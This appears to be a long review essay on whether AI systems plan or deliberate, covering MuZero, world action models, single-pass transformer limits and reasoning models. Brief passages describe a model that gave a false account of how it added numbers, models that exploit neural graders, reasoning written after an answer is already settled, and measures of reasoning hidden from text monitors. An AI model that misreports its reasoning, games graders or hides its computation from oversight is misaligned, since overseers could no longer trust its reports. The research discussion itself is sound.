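Replacing MuZero's tree search, which mostly follows the policy's suggestions, with a search that tries every action in turn made performance collapse, even with the true simulator. The agent's value estimates were poor for situations that its policy rarely leads to, so a search that visited those situations would sometimes find one whose estimated value was far too high. Planning therefore depended on a trained policy to keep the search to familiar situations.

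This casts doubt on the usual argument that planning helps when circumstances change. Hamrick and colleagues also tested that argument by moving agents trained on a few mazes in the simplified Pac-Man game to unfamiliar ones. Searching with the learned model helped very slightly at first, then hurt performance as the searches grew longer. Searching with the true simulator helped more, particularly for agents that had seen few mazes, but not nearly as much as training on the new mazes would have. The tasks in the study are mostly games in which the agent sees everything and little happens by chance, and Hamrick and colleagues suspect that many popular tasks don't require much reasoning. The results still count against the idea that adding search to a narrow policy is enough to make it flexible.

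### A policy that has learned from the planner needs it less

More recent agents for simulated robots are less uniform in how they choose. TD-MPC2 plans before every action, starting from a policy network's suggestions and evaluating more than 9,000 predicted steps. *Inference Time Policy Optimization for Offline RL with Differentiable World Models* (2026) treats the progress from Dreamer to this kind of agent as evidence that using a world model when choosing an action can work better than using it only in training. But the two kinds of agent also learn differently, so switching off the planner in a single trained agent is more informative than comparing them.

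*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) reports this comparison for TD-MPC2 and for BMPC, a descendant of TD-MPC2 whose policy learns by imitating the planner. Each set of tests contains eight tasks. Higher scores are always better, but the scales differ.

| Tests | TD-MPC2, policy alone | TD-MPC2 with planning | BMPC, policy alone | BMPC with planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Control (score out of 1,000) | 367 | 657 | 706 | 711 |
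| HumanoidBench (score) | 224 | 761 | 428 | 769 |
| Meta-World (success rate) | 38% | 67% | 83% | 58% |

TD-MPC2 depends heavily on its planner. BMPC performs almost as well without its planner on the first set of tasks, apparently because its policy has already learned what it can from planning. Planning still helps BMPC on HumanoidBench, where a simulated humanoid does tasks such as climbing stairs. It seems to have made BMPC worse on Meta-World, where a robot arm handles objects, but three training runs per task are weak evidence.

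Spieler and Behnke also added a planner to the original Dreamer. The actor proposes a few sequences of actions, the world model predicts their rewards, and the planner adjusts the actions to increase the predicted total. The average score rose from 182 to 298 on a task with a hopping robot and from 751 to 836 on one with a running cheetah. However, the planner also ran during training, so it changed the experience the agent learned from. Hamrick and colleagues had found that this alone can improve a policy a lot. We therefore can't tell from the higher scores how much Dreamer gains from planning when it chooses an action.

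### Robots that predict video

Researchers have the same dispute about *world action models*, which control robots and learn to predict future video along with the robot's actions. Generating the video is slow, so researchers want to know whether a robot needs to generate it while acting.

In *Fast-WAM*, Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) concluded that predicting the future when acting mostly doesn't help. On a set of simulated two-armed tasks, their model succeeded 91.8% of the time without such prediction, while two versions that did predict the future scored 90.6% and 91.3%. Removing video prediction from training lowered success to 83.8%, and in a real towel-folding task, the version trained without it succeeded only 10% of the time. Hamrick and colleagues had likewise found that in most of their tasks the model was useful mainly during training.

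Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, repeated the comparison under less familiar conditions and got a different result. Their two versions had the same architecture, data and training budget. The part that chooses actions could use the model's representation of future frames in one version, but had only the current frame in the other.

| Test | With future frames | Current frame only |
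|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 97.75% | 96.85% |
| Altered conditions, such as camera angle, lighting or layout | 67.72% | 53.75% |
| Only 10 demonstrations of each task in training | 96.95% | 88.50% |
| New tasks, known only from video without action data | 69.90% | 5.90% |

Yuan and colleagues were right about familiar tasks, but the benefit appears on unfamiliar ones. *GlanceWAM* (2026) likewise reports a 7.8% gain on simulated kitchen tasks from predicting future images while acting.

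Zhou and colleagues' model normally turns random noise into a clear video of the future in ten passes. When they stopped it after the first pass, with the future frames still pure noise, it kept almost all of its advantage. The other nine passes added at most 1.8 percentage points. Whatever the robot gets from the future frames, it doesn't need a finished picture of the future to get it. The robot also doesn't compare the results of different actions, so it isn't doing decision-time planning, even though it uses a world model when it chooses.

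*Beyond Visual Quality* (2026) tested a comparison of alternatives. In each of 64 situations from four tasks, a world action model proposed 16 sequences of actions. Picking one at random succeeded 50.2% of the time, and picking the one with the highest learned value succeeded 51.6% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. A chooser that knew how every candidate would turn out would have succeeded 59.4% of the time. The candidates therefore sometimes included better actions, but the robot's value estimates could not reliably identify them.

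## Language models that answer without written reasoning

People who apply dual-process labels to language models usually classify a direct answer as System 1. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023) gives the standard reason, which is that the text passes through the network's layers once, in one direction, to produce a probability for every possible next token. But the policy network of the chess engine Leela also works in a single pass, and its representation of a later move affects the move it plays. Whether a direct answer is reflexive therefore depends on what the layers compute and how many passes the answer takes.

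### What fits into one forward pass

A standard language model applies the same number of layers to 2 + 2 as to a large maze, as Ge and Liao (2026) point out in *Can a Neural Network Think Before It Speaks?* Many calculations run in parallel within a layer, but a calculation that needs another's result has to happen in the next layer. The number of layers therefore limits how long a chain of dependent steps can be.

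Complexity theorists describe this limit with TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length, as long as the circuits don't grow too fast in size. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without written reasoning inside this class. One problem that probably lies outside it, described in *Let Me Think!* (2025), is deciding whether any path connects two points in a network of links. If standard assumptions in complexity theory hold, no transformer of fixed depth can do this for networks of every size. Making the layers wider doesn't help much, but *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that it is enough for depth to grow with the logarithm of the input's length.

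A little extra depth can let a network follow much longer chains of steps. Suppose a list gives the next town after each town, and the question is where a traveller ends up after 1,024 moves. Following the list one move at a time takes 1,024 steps. But one round of computation could work out, for every town at once, where two moves lead. The next could combine these into jumps of four, and the tenth would reach 1,024. A network with a fixed number of layers still fails when the number of moves is large enough, though perhaps not at any number that people ask about. The theorems concern inputs that grow without limit, so they rarely show whether a model can answer a particular short question in one pass.

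Written tokens raise the limit on sequential computation because the model takes them back in as input. A layer can use what lower layers computed for earlier tokens, but only the written token carries information from the top layer back to the bottom one. A 60-layer model computes a one-token answer through 60 layers in sequence. If it writes ten tokens of working first, the answer can depend on 11 passes, or up to 660 layers in sequence.

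How much written reasoning helps depends on how many tokens the model writes. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) finds that written reasoning adds little when the number of steps grows only logarithmically with the length of the input, but adds a good deal on inherently sequential problems when the number grows in proportion to that length. The experiments in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) are consistent with this, since written reasoning helped on inherently sequential tasks but not on tasks a network can do in parallel.

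A model may work out a problem while writing a 300-word answer, even if it writes no reasoning first. The System 1 label fits one-word answers better, and early experiments with trick questions mixed one-word and longer answers.

### The errors that disappeared

Hagendorff and colleagues gave ten OpenAI models 150 newly written cognitive reflection test problems and compared their answers with those of 455 people. The test consists of problems like the one about the bat and the ball. In another, a colony of bats doubles in size every day and fills a cave in 60 days, and the question is when the cave was half full. The correct answer is 59 days, though 30 is tempting.

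| | Correct | Tempting wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% |

The smallest and oldest models mostly gave evasive or garbled replies. The humanlike errors became common only as the models got better at understanding the questions, but ChatGPT made few of them.

When the researchers told the ChatGPT models to give the shortest possible answer without reasoning, ChatGPT-3.5 did about as well as before, and ChatGPT-4 fell only from 95% to 88% correct. Their accuracy therefore doesn't seem to depend mainly on writing out their working, although they did so in most of their replies when not told to be brief. Written working may still help some models, since telling GPT-3 to use algebra raised its share of correct answers from 5% to 28%.

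Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that these models have well-developed intuitions, and they showed that GPT-3 could acquire something similar when solved problems of the same type were placed before each question. Seven examples raised its accuracy on the doubling problems from 12% to 92%, with no written reasoning. The answer to every doubling problem is the total time minus one unit, so a model can get them right by applying that rule, whatever the problem describes. The researchers also concede that some models may have been trained on enough similar puzzles to solve them from memory. A correct direct answer is therefore poor evidence of deliberation, as it was for the people in Bago and De Neys's experiments who gave the right answer at once.

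The models' errors are also hard to interpret. Hagendorff and colleagues argue that language models lack the machinery to deliberate internally, so their intuitive but wrong answers can only come from a process like System 1. This argument infers the process from the architecture rather than from the answers. If it is right, every answer given without written reasoning comes from such a process, whether correct or not, and the reflection test can't provide any further information about which process produced it.

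Many errors also don't look intuitive. When GPT-3 used algebra, its tempting errors fell from 80% to 29%, but its other errors rose from 15% to 43%, mostly because it set up or carried out the calculation badly. *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* reports that most wrong answers on a wider set of reasoning tasks were not the ones that human biases produce. GPT-3.5 showed humanlike biases most often, but in only 21.7% of cases.

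An error can look like overthinking but may be closer to a reflex. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) gave nine recent models questions that were phrased like riddles but had no trick in them. On average, the models looked for a trick in 49.7% of trials, compared with 82.7% for genuine riddles. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually took the plain questions literally, but every other model looked for a trick in more than a third of them. The riddle format alone seems to trigger this search in the models, whereas a person who made the same mistake might be thinking too hard.

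In an earlier version of the reflection study, *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) came closer to identifying a mechanism by rewording the problems to remove the misleading phrases. GPT-3 then correctly answered all of the bat-and-ball problems and 98% of the doubling problems. Hagendorff and Fabi suspect that the original phrases had triggered a simple subtraction or division. That is plausible, but removing "more than" from a problem about prices also makes it easier, so the result can't show how much of the error came from the phrase itself.

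### Chaining facts

Questions that need an unstated intermediate result are more informative, because researchers can look for that result inside the network. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it wrote "Austin". To trace how it got there, they built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million *features*, units of activity that often correspond to recognisable concepts. In the copy, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin".

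Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated those for California, and the model wrote "Sacramento". It had therefore worked out the state as a step towards the capital, within one pass. A more direct association between Dallas and Austin also contributed to the original answer, alongside this two-step inference. The example is a selected success, since the method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

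Models often fail at such questions even when they have stored both facts. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews work showing that a model may retrieve the intermediate fact correctly but not use it in its higher layers. One possible reason is the order of the layers. If a model stores the fact about Texas in its lower layers, and "Texas" only becomes available higher up, the pass has already passed the layers where the model could look up that fact.

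*Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) reports results that fit this explanation. Zhang and Chen trained networks on an artificial set of facts, then asked two-step questions whose intermediate item had not appeared in any two-step training example. A standard transformer and a looped transformer both answered almost none of them, even though the looped transformer goes through its layers twice, giving it a second chance to look up the second fact. Zhang and Chen then designed a looped network that passes the intermediate item to the second round as an input token. Two of its three variants answered almost every question.

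However, they had trained these variants to predict only the answers. When they trained the same design to predict every token, as developers train language models, its accuracy rose and then declined, although it could still recall both facts. So a network with enough layers and all the necessary knowledge may still not learn to combine the facts.

Language models can have difficulty combining facts even when the prompt states them. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), newly trained models were given three people's birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another. They then had to give a birth year that could be found only by combining both kinds of statement. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The best models, which had 8 billion parameters, were right about 50% of the time, but they lost most of their advantage over guessing when 500 tokens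 of other text were added.

### Minutes of human work

The largest commercial models do much better. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, working with Redwood Research and others, measured how much better in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They extended earlier research by Ryan Greenblatt, testing 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, knowledge, tool use and safety-related questions. Prompts and restrictions on the output format kept the models from writing any reasoning (a "chain of thought", or CoT) before they answered.

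The result for each model is a *50% time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. The researchers had measured human times for some benchmarks and ran small trials for others. For the rest, they used estimates by Claude Opus 4.7. They then fitted a curve to each model's results, which one can write as

success(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, h is the time horizon, and k sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is 50%.

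GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled every 373 days since 2019. Horizons for software tasks with written reasoning have doubled about twice as fast. Ward and colleagues say the two trends diverged after GPT-4 because most of the later gains came from written reasoning. They also measured difficulty by the fewest reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an older reasoning model, needed for each question. By that measure, GPT-5.5's horizon was about 1,500 tokens.

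These figures are very uncertain. The 95% interval is 167 to 691 days for the doubling time and 50 seconds to 62 minutes for GPT-5.5's horizon. Some of the questions test recall more than reasoning, which may inflate the horizon, but reasoning models may do worse than they could when forced to answer in an unfamiliar format.

A September 2026 update, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, had a different problem because the tests were almost too easy for OpenAI's newer model. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of 37 benchmarks. The fitted curve was so flat that it put the horizon for short answers at 2.5 hours, with no meaningful upper limit. To get a more sensible figure, the analysts added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. Their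 best guess is 15 to 40 minutes.

The estimate depends heavily on the invented data. It is over an hour with one invented benchmark and about 16 minutes with 20. Another comparison, suggested in an appendix, uses only the benchmarks that give a usable horizon of their own. Astra's median horizon on these is two to three minutes, no better than GPT-5.5's overall figure, but this leaves out the tests that Astra has mastered.

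The raw scores are easier to trust. Without written reasoning, Astra solved 78% of chess puzzles, compared with 34% for GPT-5.5, and 77% of a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 39%. On a task that requires following a chain of up to ten look-ups, Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.5 scored 63%. Astra was only slightly better at Sudoku, with 31% compared with 25%. Ward and colleagues expected horizons of about seven minutes by 2028, which Astra has probably already passed.

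On the fitted curve, where k is about 0.55, Astra succeeds on 80% of tasks that take a person a minute and a half and on about 22% of those that take three hours. Its horizon of 19 minutes therefore does not mean that it reliably does everything a person could do in 19 minutes.

A network may do in one step, with many computations running in parallel, what takes a person several steps, so the 19-minute figure does not mean that the model carries out 19 minutes' worth of steps in sequence. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the sum as near 92, while another used a memorised table to find that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1, much as Wason and Evans's participants described a logic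 they had not used.

Another result from the Astra tests supports this. Adding a meaningless count from 1 to 500 to the prompt raised Astra's score on the competition problems by about 12 points. Astra read these numbers rather than writing them, so they allowed more parallel calculation but added no sequential passes. On another benchmark, a count of just ten lowered the score by 14 points.

### The rhyme comes first

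A language model can represent candidate rhymes several passes before it writes one. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line that ended in "grab it", and the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line.

These features affected the whole line. The features for "rabbit" promoted the word "like", which led towards a comparison with an animal. When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the line ended with the matching word in 70% of cases. In the carrot poem, the injection worked only at the line break. The researchers found planned words in about half of the poems they examined, so the model may not always plan its rhymes, or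 the method may miss some plans.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) looked for the same thing in 23 openly available models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using a simpler intervention. They averaged a model's activity at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain", subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", and added the difference to the model's activity at the end of a new first line. In most models, the second line then rhymed with "pain" about as often as the model rhymed correctly without the intervention.

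The researchers removed the first line and the final word, then had each model complete the remaining text, to test whether that text led up to the rhyme. All the models chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, although nothing in the prompt now called for a rhyme. The effect was weaker in smaller models. In a second task, where the answer was a noun, steering a model from "eye" towards "heart" also changed the preceding article from "an" to "a".

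A choice made in one pass can therefore guide the next several, so the words are not all separate reflexes. But this planning is modest. The model has two candidate words available, and neither study shows it predicting how each line would turn out and comparing the results. A practised poet could think of "rabbit" automatically and still write towards it. A better test would make the planned word undesirable, for example by asking for a poem without animals, and check whether the model chooses "habit" before the line begins.

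### Repeating layers without writing

Looped networks run the same layers several times before they produce any output, so they can take many steps in sequence without putting any into words. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that, for the same number of rounds, a looped transformer can do any deterministic computation that written reasoning can.

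Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* offers a way to count these hidden steps. It measures the longest chain of elementary operations that a system can perform without passing through text. For a standard transformer this is roughly

layers × (4 log₂ d + log₂ n + 17)

with d the width of the network, n the length of the text, and both logarithms rounded up. With 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 65,536 tokens, the depth is 60 × (52 + 16 + 17) = 5,100. Written reasoning doesn't increase it, however long, because every token interrupts the chain. Running the layers four times would raise it to 20,400, and no open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000.

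Small looped networks have done well on puzzles. Ge and Liao describe the Hierarchical Reasoning Model of 2025, which has 27 million parameters and was trained on about 1,000 examples. It scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, while o3-mini scored 34.5% with written reasoning. On Sudoku, its early guesses break the rules in many places, but the violations disappear in later rounds. Later versions showed that the hierarchy hardly matters, since a single block of layers, applied repeatedly, does as well on Sudoku if every round still has access to the original puzzle.

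This comes closer to deliberative control than most one-pass answers do, since later rounds correct earlier ones and the last round gives the answer. Like DRC, the network needs no words. It may not consider alternatives, though, because it seems to improve a single draft. Each puzzle also has only one correct solution, and Ge and Liao leave open whether the method will work for language. Zhang and Chen's looped transformer failed to combine two facts, which is a reason to doubt that it will.

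The question may already matter for commercial models. The trade publication Forkast reported in 2026 that GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth, while Redwood Research says only that public evidence is consistent with a deeper architecture. If Astra does use it, "without written reasoning" describes only its output and not how it chooses, because its direct answers come from more sequential computation than a standard model of its size could do. That extra computation might explain part of its jump in the tests.

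### Reasoning absorbed by training

Developers can also train a model to answer directly where it used to write out steps. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) describes a method that removes the written steps a few at a time during training until only the answer remains. AlphaGo Zero's policy network learns from its searches in a similar way, and in both cases it is uncertain what the network has learned. The language model may have stored the answers, it may have found a shortcut, like subtracting one day in the doubling problems, or it may still go through the steps inside its layers, as long as they fit.

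We can't tell from the training method whether the model still performs the intermediate step internally, but researchers could test this with the Dallas question. Suppose a model used to write that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, and now just writes "Austin". They could replace its internal representation of Texas with that of California. If it then writes "Sacramento", it still uses the intermediate step. They could also state in the prompt that Texas has moved its capital to Houston. A model that has only stored a link from Dallas to Austin would still write "Austin".

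## Reasoning models

Deng and colleagues trained a model to leave out its written steps, whereas developers of reasoning models train theirs to write hundreds or thousands of tokens before answering. This allows more sequential computation than a single forward pass and makes reasoning models the strongest candidates for deliberative control among language models. Length alone is not enough, because the answer must also depend on steps that weigh alternatives and can be overturned.

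### A reward for answers, not for steps

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained two reasoning models. DeepSeek started with a base model, which had only learned to predict text, and trained it by reinforcement learning on problems in mathematics, coding and logic. DeepSeek prompted the model to write its reasoning between two markers and then give an answer. It rewarded the model for correct answers, which a program could check, and for using the markers properly, but not for the quality of its reasoning. DeepSeek chose not to have another neural network grade the reasoning, because models in long training runs learn to exploit such graders.

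For each question, the model writes 16 responses, and the training method compares them with one another:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If 4 of the 16 responses are correct, and we ignore the reward for the markers, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The advantage applies to the whole response, so an unnecessary step in a correct response gets the same credit as the step that solved the problem.

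DeepSeek called the model trained only in this way R1-Zero. During training, its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning grew steadily longer, and it checked its work and tried other approaches more often. At one point, it suddenly began to use "wait" much more when going back over its steps.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek added supervised training on readable examples, a reward for keeping to one language, and later rewards for helpfulness and safety. The language reward made the model slightly worse at solving problems.

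Both models learned by model-free reinforcement learning, which, as with the Sokoban network DRC, does not reveal how the trained model chooses.

### Thinking as an action

It is surprising that model-free reinforcement learning produces thinking, because a thought earns no reward and changes nothing in the world. In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) try to explain when it will. They add a *thought state* τ and a set of *thought actions* to the usual state s and action a of reinforcement learning. At each step, the agent either acts on the world or takes a thought action, which earns no reward, leaves s unchanged, and changes τ to τ′.

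The policy takes both s and τ as input, so changing τ can change what the agent does next. For a language model, s is the question plus the graded part of the response, and τ is the ungraded reasoning text.

Hanna and Corrado assume that a thought action always has the same effect on a given thought state, that some reward is always within reach, and that no reward is negative. Without the last assumption, an agent might think forever to put off a penalty. Thinking has a cost, because it delays the reward and later reward counts for less. A learner that improves its policy step by step will therefore switch to a thought action only if

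γ v(s,τ′) > max q(s,τ,a)

The left side is the value of continuing with the current policy from the new thought state, discounted by one step. The right side is the value of the best immediate action in the world. Suppose γ is 0.9, the best immediate action is worth 0.3, and the agent's policy would earn 0.8 after the thought. Thinking is better, because 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is more than 0.3. If the agent later learns an immediate action worth 0.75, it will stop thinking in that situation. The same comparison determines how long to think, since another thought is worthwhile only while the improvement outweighs the delay.

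Thinking therefore emerges only if the agent's initial policy already performs better in some thought states than in others. Otherwise, changing the thought state gains nothing. Hanna and Corrado illustrate this with a corridor of ten positions and a goal at the right-hand end. The agent initially walks towards the goal in one thought state and away from it in the other. After one round of improvement, it switches to the better thought state before walking to the goal. After four rounds, it walks straight there from nearby positions, and after ten it never thinks.

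The last result holds in general in their model, where the best possible policy never thinks because the agent could take the same action immediately and be rewarded sooner. But the proof assumes the policy can be any mapping from states to actions. Some problems may be too long for a language model to solve in one pass with any weights, so written steps could keep helping no matter how long it trained.

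Their second demonstration is a 5-by-5 grid in which the agent can move or output the letter A, B or C. The letters have no effect on the grid. First, a small transformer learned to imitate a demonstrator that headed for the lower right corner after an A and the upper left corner after a B, occasionally changing letters on the way. It then learned a new task by reinforcement learning, with a reward only for visiting the lower right corner and then the upper left. It soon learned to output A, walk to the lower right, output B, and walk to the upper left.

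A copy that could not output letters learned much more slowly. It could still learn because moving down two or three times in a row also triggered the routine for the lower right corner. Agents without the earlier training never learned the task, whether or not they could output letters.

The agent in the grid thinks in Hanna and Corrado's sense, but it does not deliberate. Outputting A works like a cue that starts a learned routine, and nothing suggests that the agent predicts where the routine leads or compares it with another routine. Hanna and Corrado say that their model of thinking includes no prediction or search. Their theory can explain why rewarding a model for its answers leads it to write out reasoning, but not what that reasoning does.

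They also checked whether language models meet the starting condition, by asking 11 of them to add five four-digit numbers. Qwen2.5-7B gave the right answer 5% of the time when it had to answer immediately, and 96% when the prompt also contained the running totals. For Llama-2-7B, the figures were 0% and 49%. So these models behave better in some thought states. However, the researchers had worked out the totals themselves, which left the models with only the last addition, so the test does not show that the models would have reached that thought state on their own.

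### What training adds to a base model

If Hanna and Corrado are right, reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* by trying to rebuild reasoning models from their base models. They studied nine pairs of base and reasoning models. Four of the reasoning models had learned through reinforcement learning alone, and four through *distillation*, which means imitating reasoning written by another model, in this case DeepSeek-R1. The ninth, QwQ-32B, had learned from demonstrations and then through reinforcement learning.

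For each pair, they first sorted the reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 categories according to the internal activity behind them. Each category corresponds to a kind of reasoning step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. They then found a pattern of activity for each category that would push the base model towards that kind of step.

Finally, they ran the reasoning model alongside the base model as the base model solved problems. Wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, the researchers used the reasoning model's activity to determine the category and added the matching pattern to the base model's activity. The table shows the results for two model pairs that share a base model. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and MATH-500 of harder ones.

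| Reasoning model | Test | Base model | Base model with added patterns | Reasoning model | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B (reinforcement learning) | GSM8K | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 94% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B (reinforcement learning) | MATH-500 | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-32B (distillation) | GSM8K | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% | 32% |
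| R1-Distill-32B (distillation) | MATH-500 | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |

On average, the method recovered about 76% of the gap for the models trained by reinforcement learning and 11% for the distilled ones. In the first group, it altered activity at only 5% to 12% of tokens. When the researchers picked categories at random for two models in this group, recovery fell from about 77% to between 20% and 28%, and patterns pointing in random directions made the base model perform worse.

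Venhoff and colleagues attribute the difference to how the models were trained. Reinforcement learning strengthens responses the model itself produced, so it can only build on steps the base model already takes at least sometimes. A distilled model copies a teacher that may reason in unfamiliar ways, which the model then has to learn. The larger distilled models recovered more of the gap than the smaller ones, perhaps because a larger base model can already reason in more of the teacher's ways.

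The title's claim is somewhat stronger than the evidence. For the two larger models trained by reinforcement learning, the method recovered only about 50% to 60% of the gap on the harder problems, so much of what those models learned is still unexplained. The low figures for distilled models could also mean that the method failed to find patterns that exist. The results are better evidence about R1-Zero than about R1, which was also trained on examples. QwQ-32B also had mixed training, and its results resembled those of the distilled models.

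Learning when to take a step does not guarantee that the step helps. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to label the behaviours in 15,282 responses from 15 small models. Depending on the test, reasoning models corrected themselves in 21% to 55% of responses, compared with 3% to 15% for ordinary models. Reasoning models also expressed doubt and tried out hypotheses far more often. But responses that expressed doubt were less likely to be correct, and trying out hypotheses made almost no difference.

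These comparisons mix easy and hard problems, and a model may express doubt because a problem is hard. The researchers therefore also had one model answer each of 250 mathematics problems eight times. On the same problem, the reasoning version's responses were right 27 percentage points more often when they contained a self-correction, compared with 8 points for the ordinary version. Expressions of doubt made no difference in the reasoning version. Self-correction therefore seems to be more than a writing style, although a model may also correct itself more when it is already close to the answer.

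### Time and tokens

Reasoning models also resemble people in which problems take them longest. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (De Varda et al., 2025) compared the length of a model's reasoning with the time people took to answer the same questions. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* describes seven types of problem, ranging from arithmetic, which took people the least time and models the shortest reasoning, to visual puzzles with coloured grids, which took the most of both. Within each type, the correlation between DeepSeek-R1's reasoning length and human response time averaged 0.57. When each type's results were averaged, the correlation across the seven types was 0.97, though one or two extreme types can easily inflate a correlation based on seven points.

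Hu and Wang (2026), who report these figures in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, tested whether the likeness depends on the model's effort setting. They gave six of the seven problem types to two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, at low, medium and high effort. The correlation across types was 0.89 at every setting, and the correlations within types hardly changed.

This stability is less informative than it seems, because the setting had little effect on how much the models wrote, and almost none on arithmetic. Hu and Wang had said in advance that an unchanged correlation would mean little if the manipulation failed. Their statistical tests were also inconclusive. They suggest that the setting only caps the length of the reasoning, while training determines how the model divides its tokens among problems.

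Hu and Wang's arithmetic results are more informative. People take longer to add numbers when they have to carry a digit, but in this study the effect was reliable only for problems written in digits, not in words. GPT-OSS-120B showed the same pattern in its reasoning length. Length therefore depends on details of the problem, which is evidence against Vankov and colleagues' suggestion that it reflects a learned habit of writing at length. Training also matters. In earlier work that Hu and Wang cite, the average correlation between reasoning length and human times was 0.64 for models trained by reinforcement learning and 0.34 for models distilled from them.

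None of this shows that people and models solve the problems in the same way, because any system that works through a problem piece by piece takes longer when there are more pieces. A child counting on her fingers and a clerk adding a column of figures are both slower with five numbers than with two. Marin Dujmović made this objection, using the example that a bird and a car may perform alike without sharing a mechanism. De Varda and colleagues replied that they claim a similarity in how the amount of processing varies with a problem's demands, not in the algorithm.

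A correlation also doesn't show that the model needed the tokens to reach its answer. It could settle on an answer early and still write more for problems that usually call for more explanation. Testing this requires checking what the model would have answered at earlier points in its reasoning.

### When the answer comes before the reasoning

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used three methods to look for the final answer at many points in the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. A probe predicted the answer from the model's internal activity. To get a forced answer, they cut the reasoning short and made the model choose immediately. A monitor, which was another language model, read the text so far and judged whether it had indicated an answer yet.

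All the questions were multiple choice. MMLU-Redux questions mostly require recall, while GPQA-Diamond questions cover graduate-level science and take several steps to answer. On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning, long before the monitor could find an answer in the text. On GPQA-Diamond, all three began near chance and improved gradually.

The researchers call reasoning *performative* when the model keeps writing as if it were still working out an answer that its internal activity already contains. They measured this by comparing how quickly each method's accuracy rose as the reasoning went on. A score near 0 means the answer appeared in the text at about the same rate as it became available inside the model.

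| Model and questions | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answer compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, recall questions | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, science questions | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, recall questions | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science questions | 0.227 | 0.185 |

One question was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". Before DeepSeek-R1 had written a word, the probe assigned over 90% probability to the answer the model eventually gave. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, so it seems to have kept weighing them after settling on an answer.

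Another question was about what a line of code would print in Python 3. The probe first predicted the Python 2 answer, with confidence rising to 90%. At the 38th step, the model wrote about the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed to a different answer. Here the written steps seem to have overturned a choice the model would otherwise have made.

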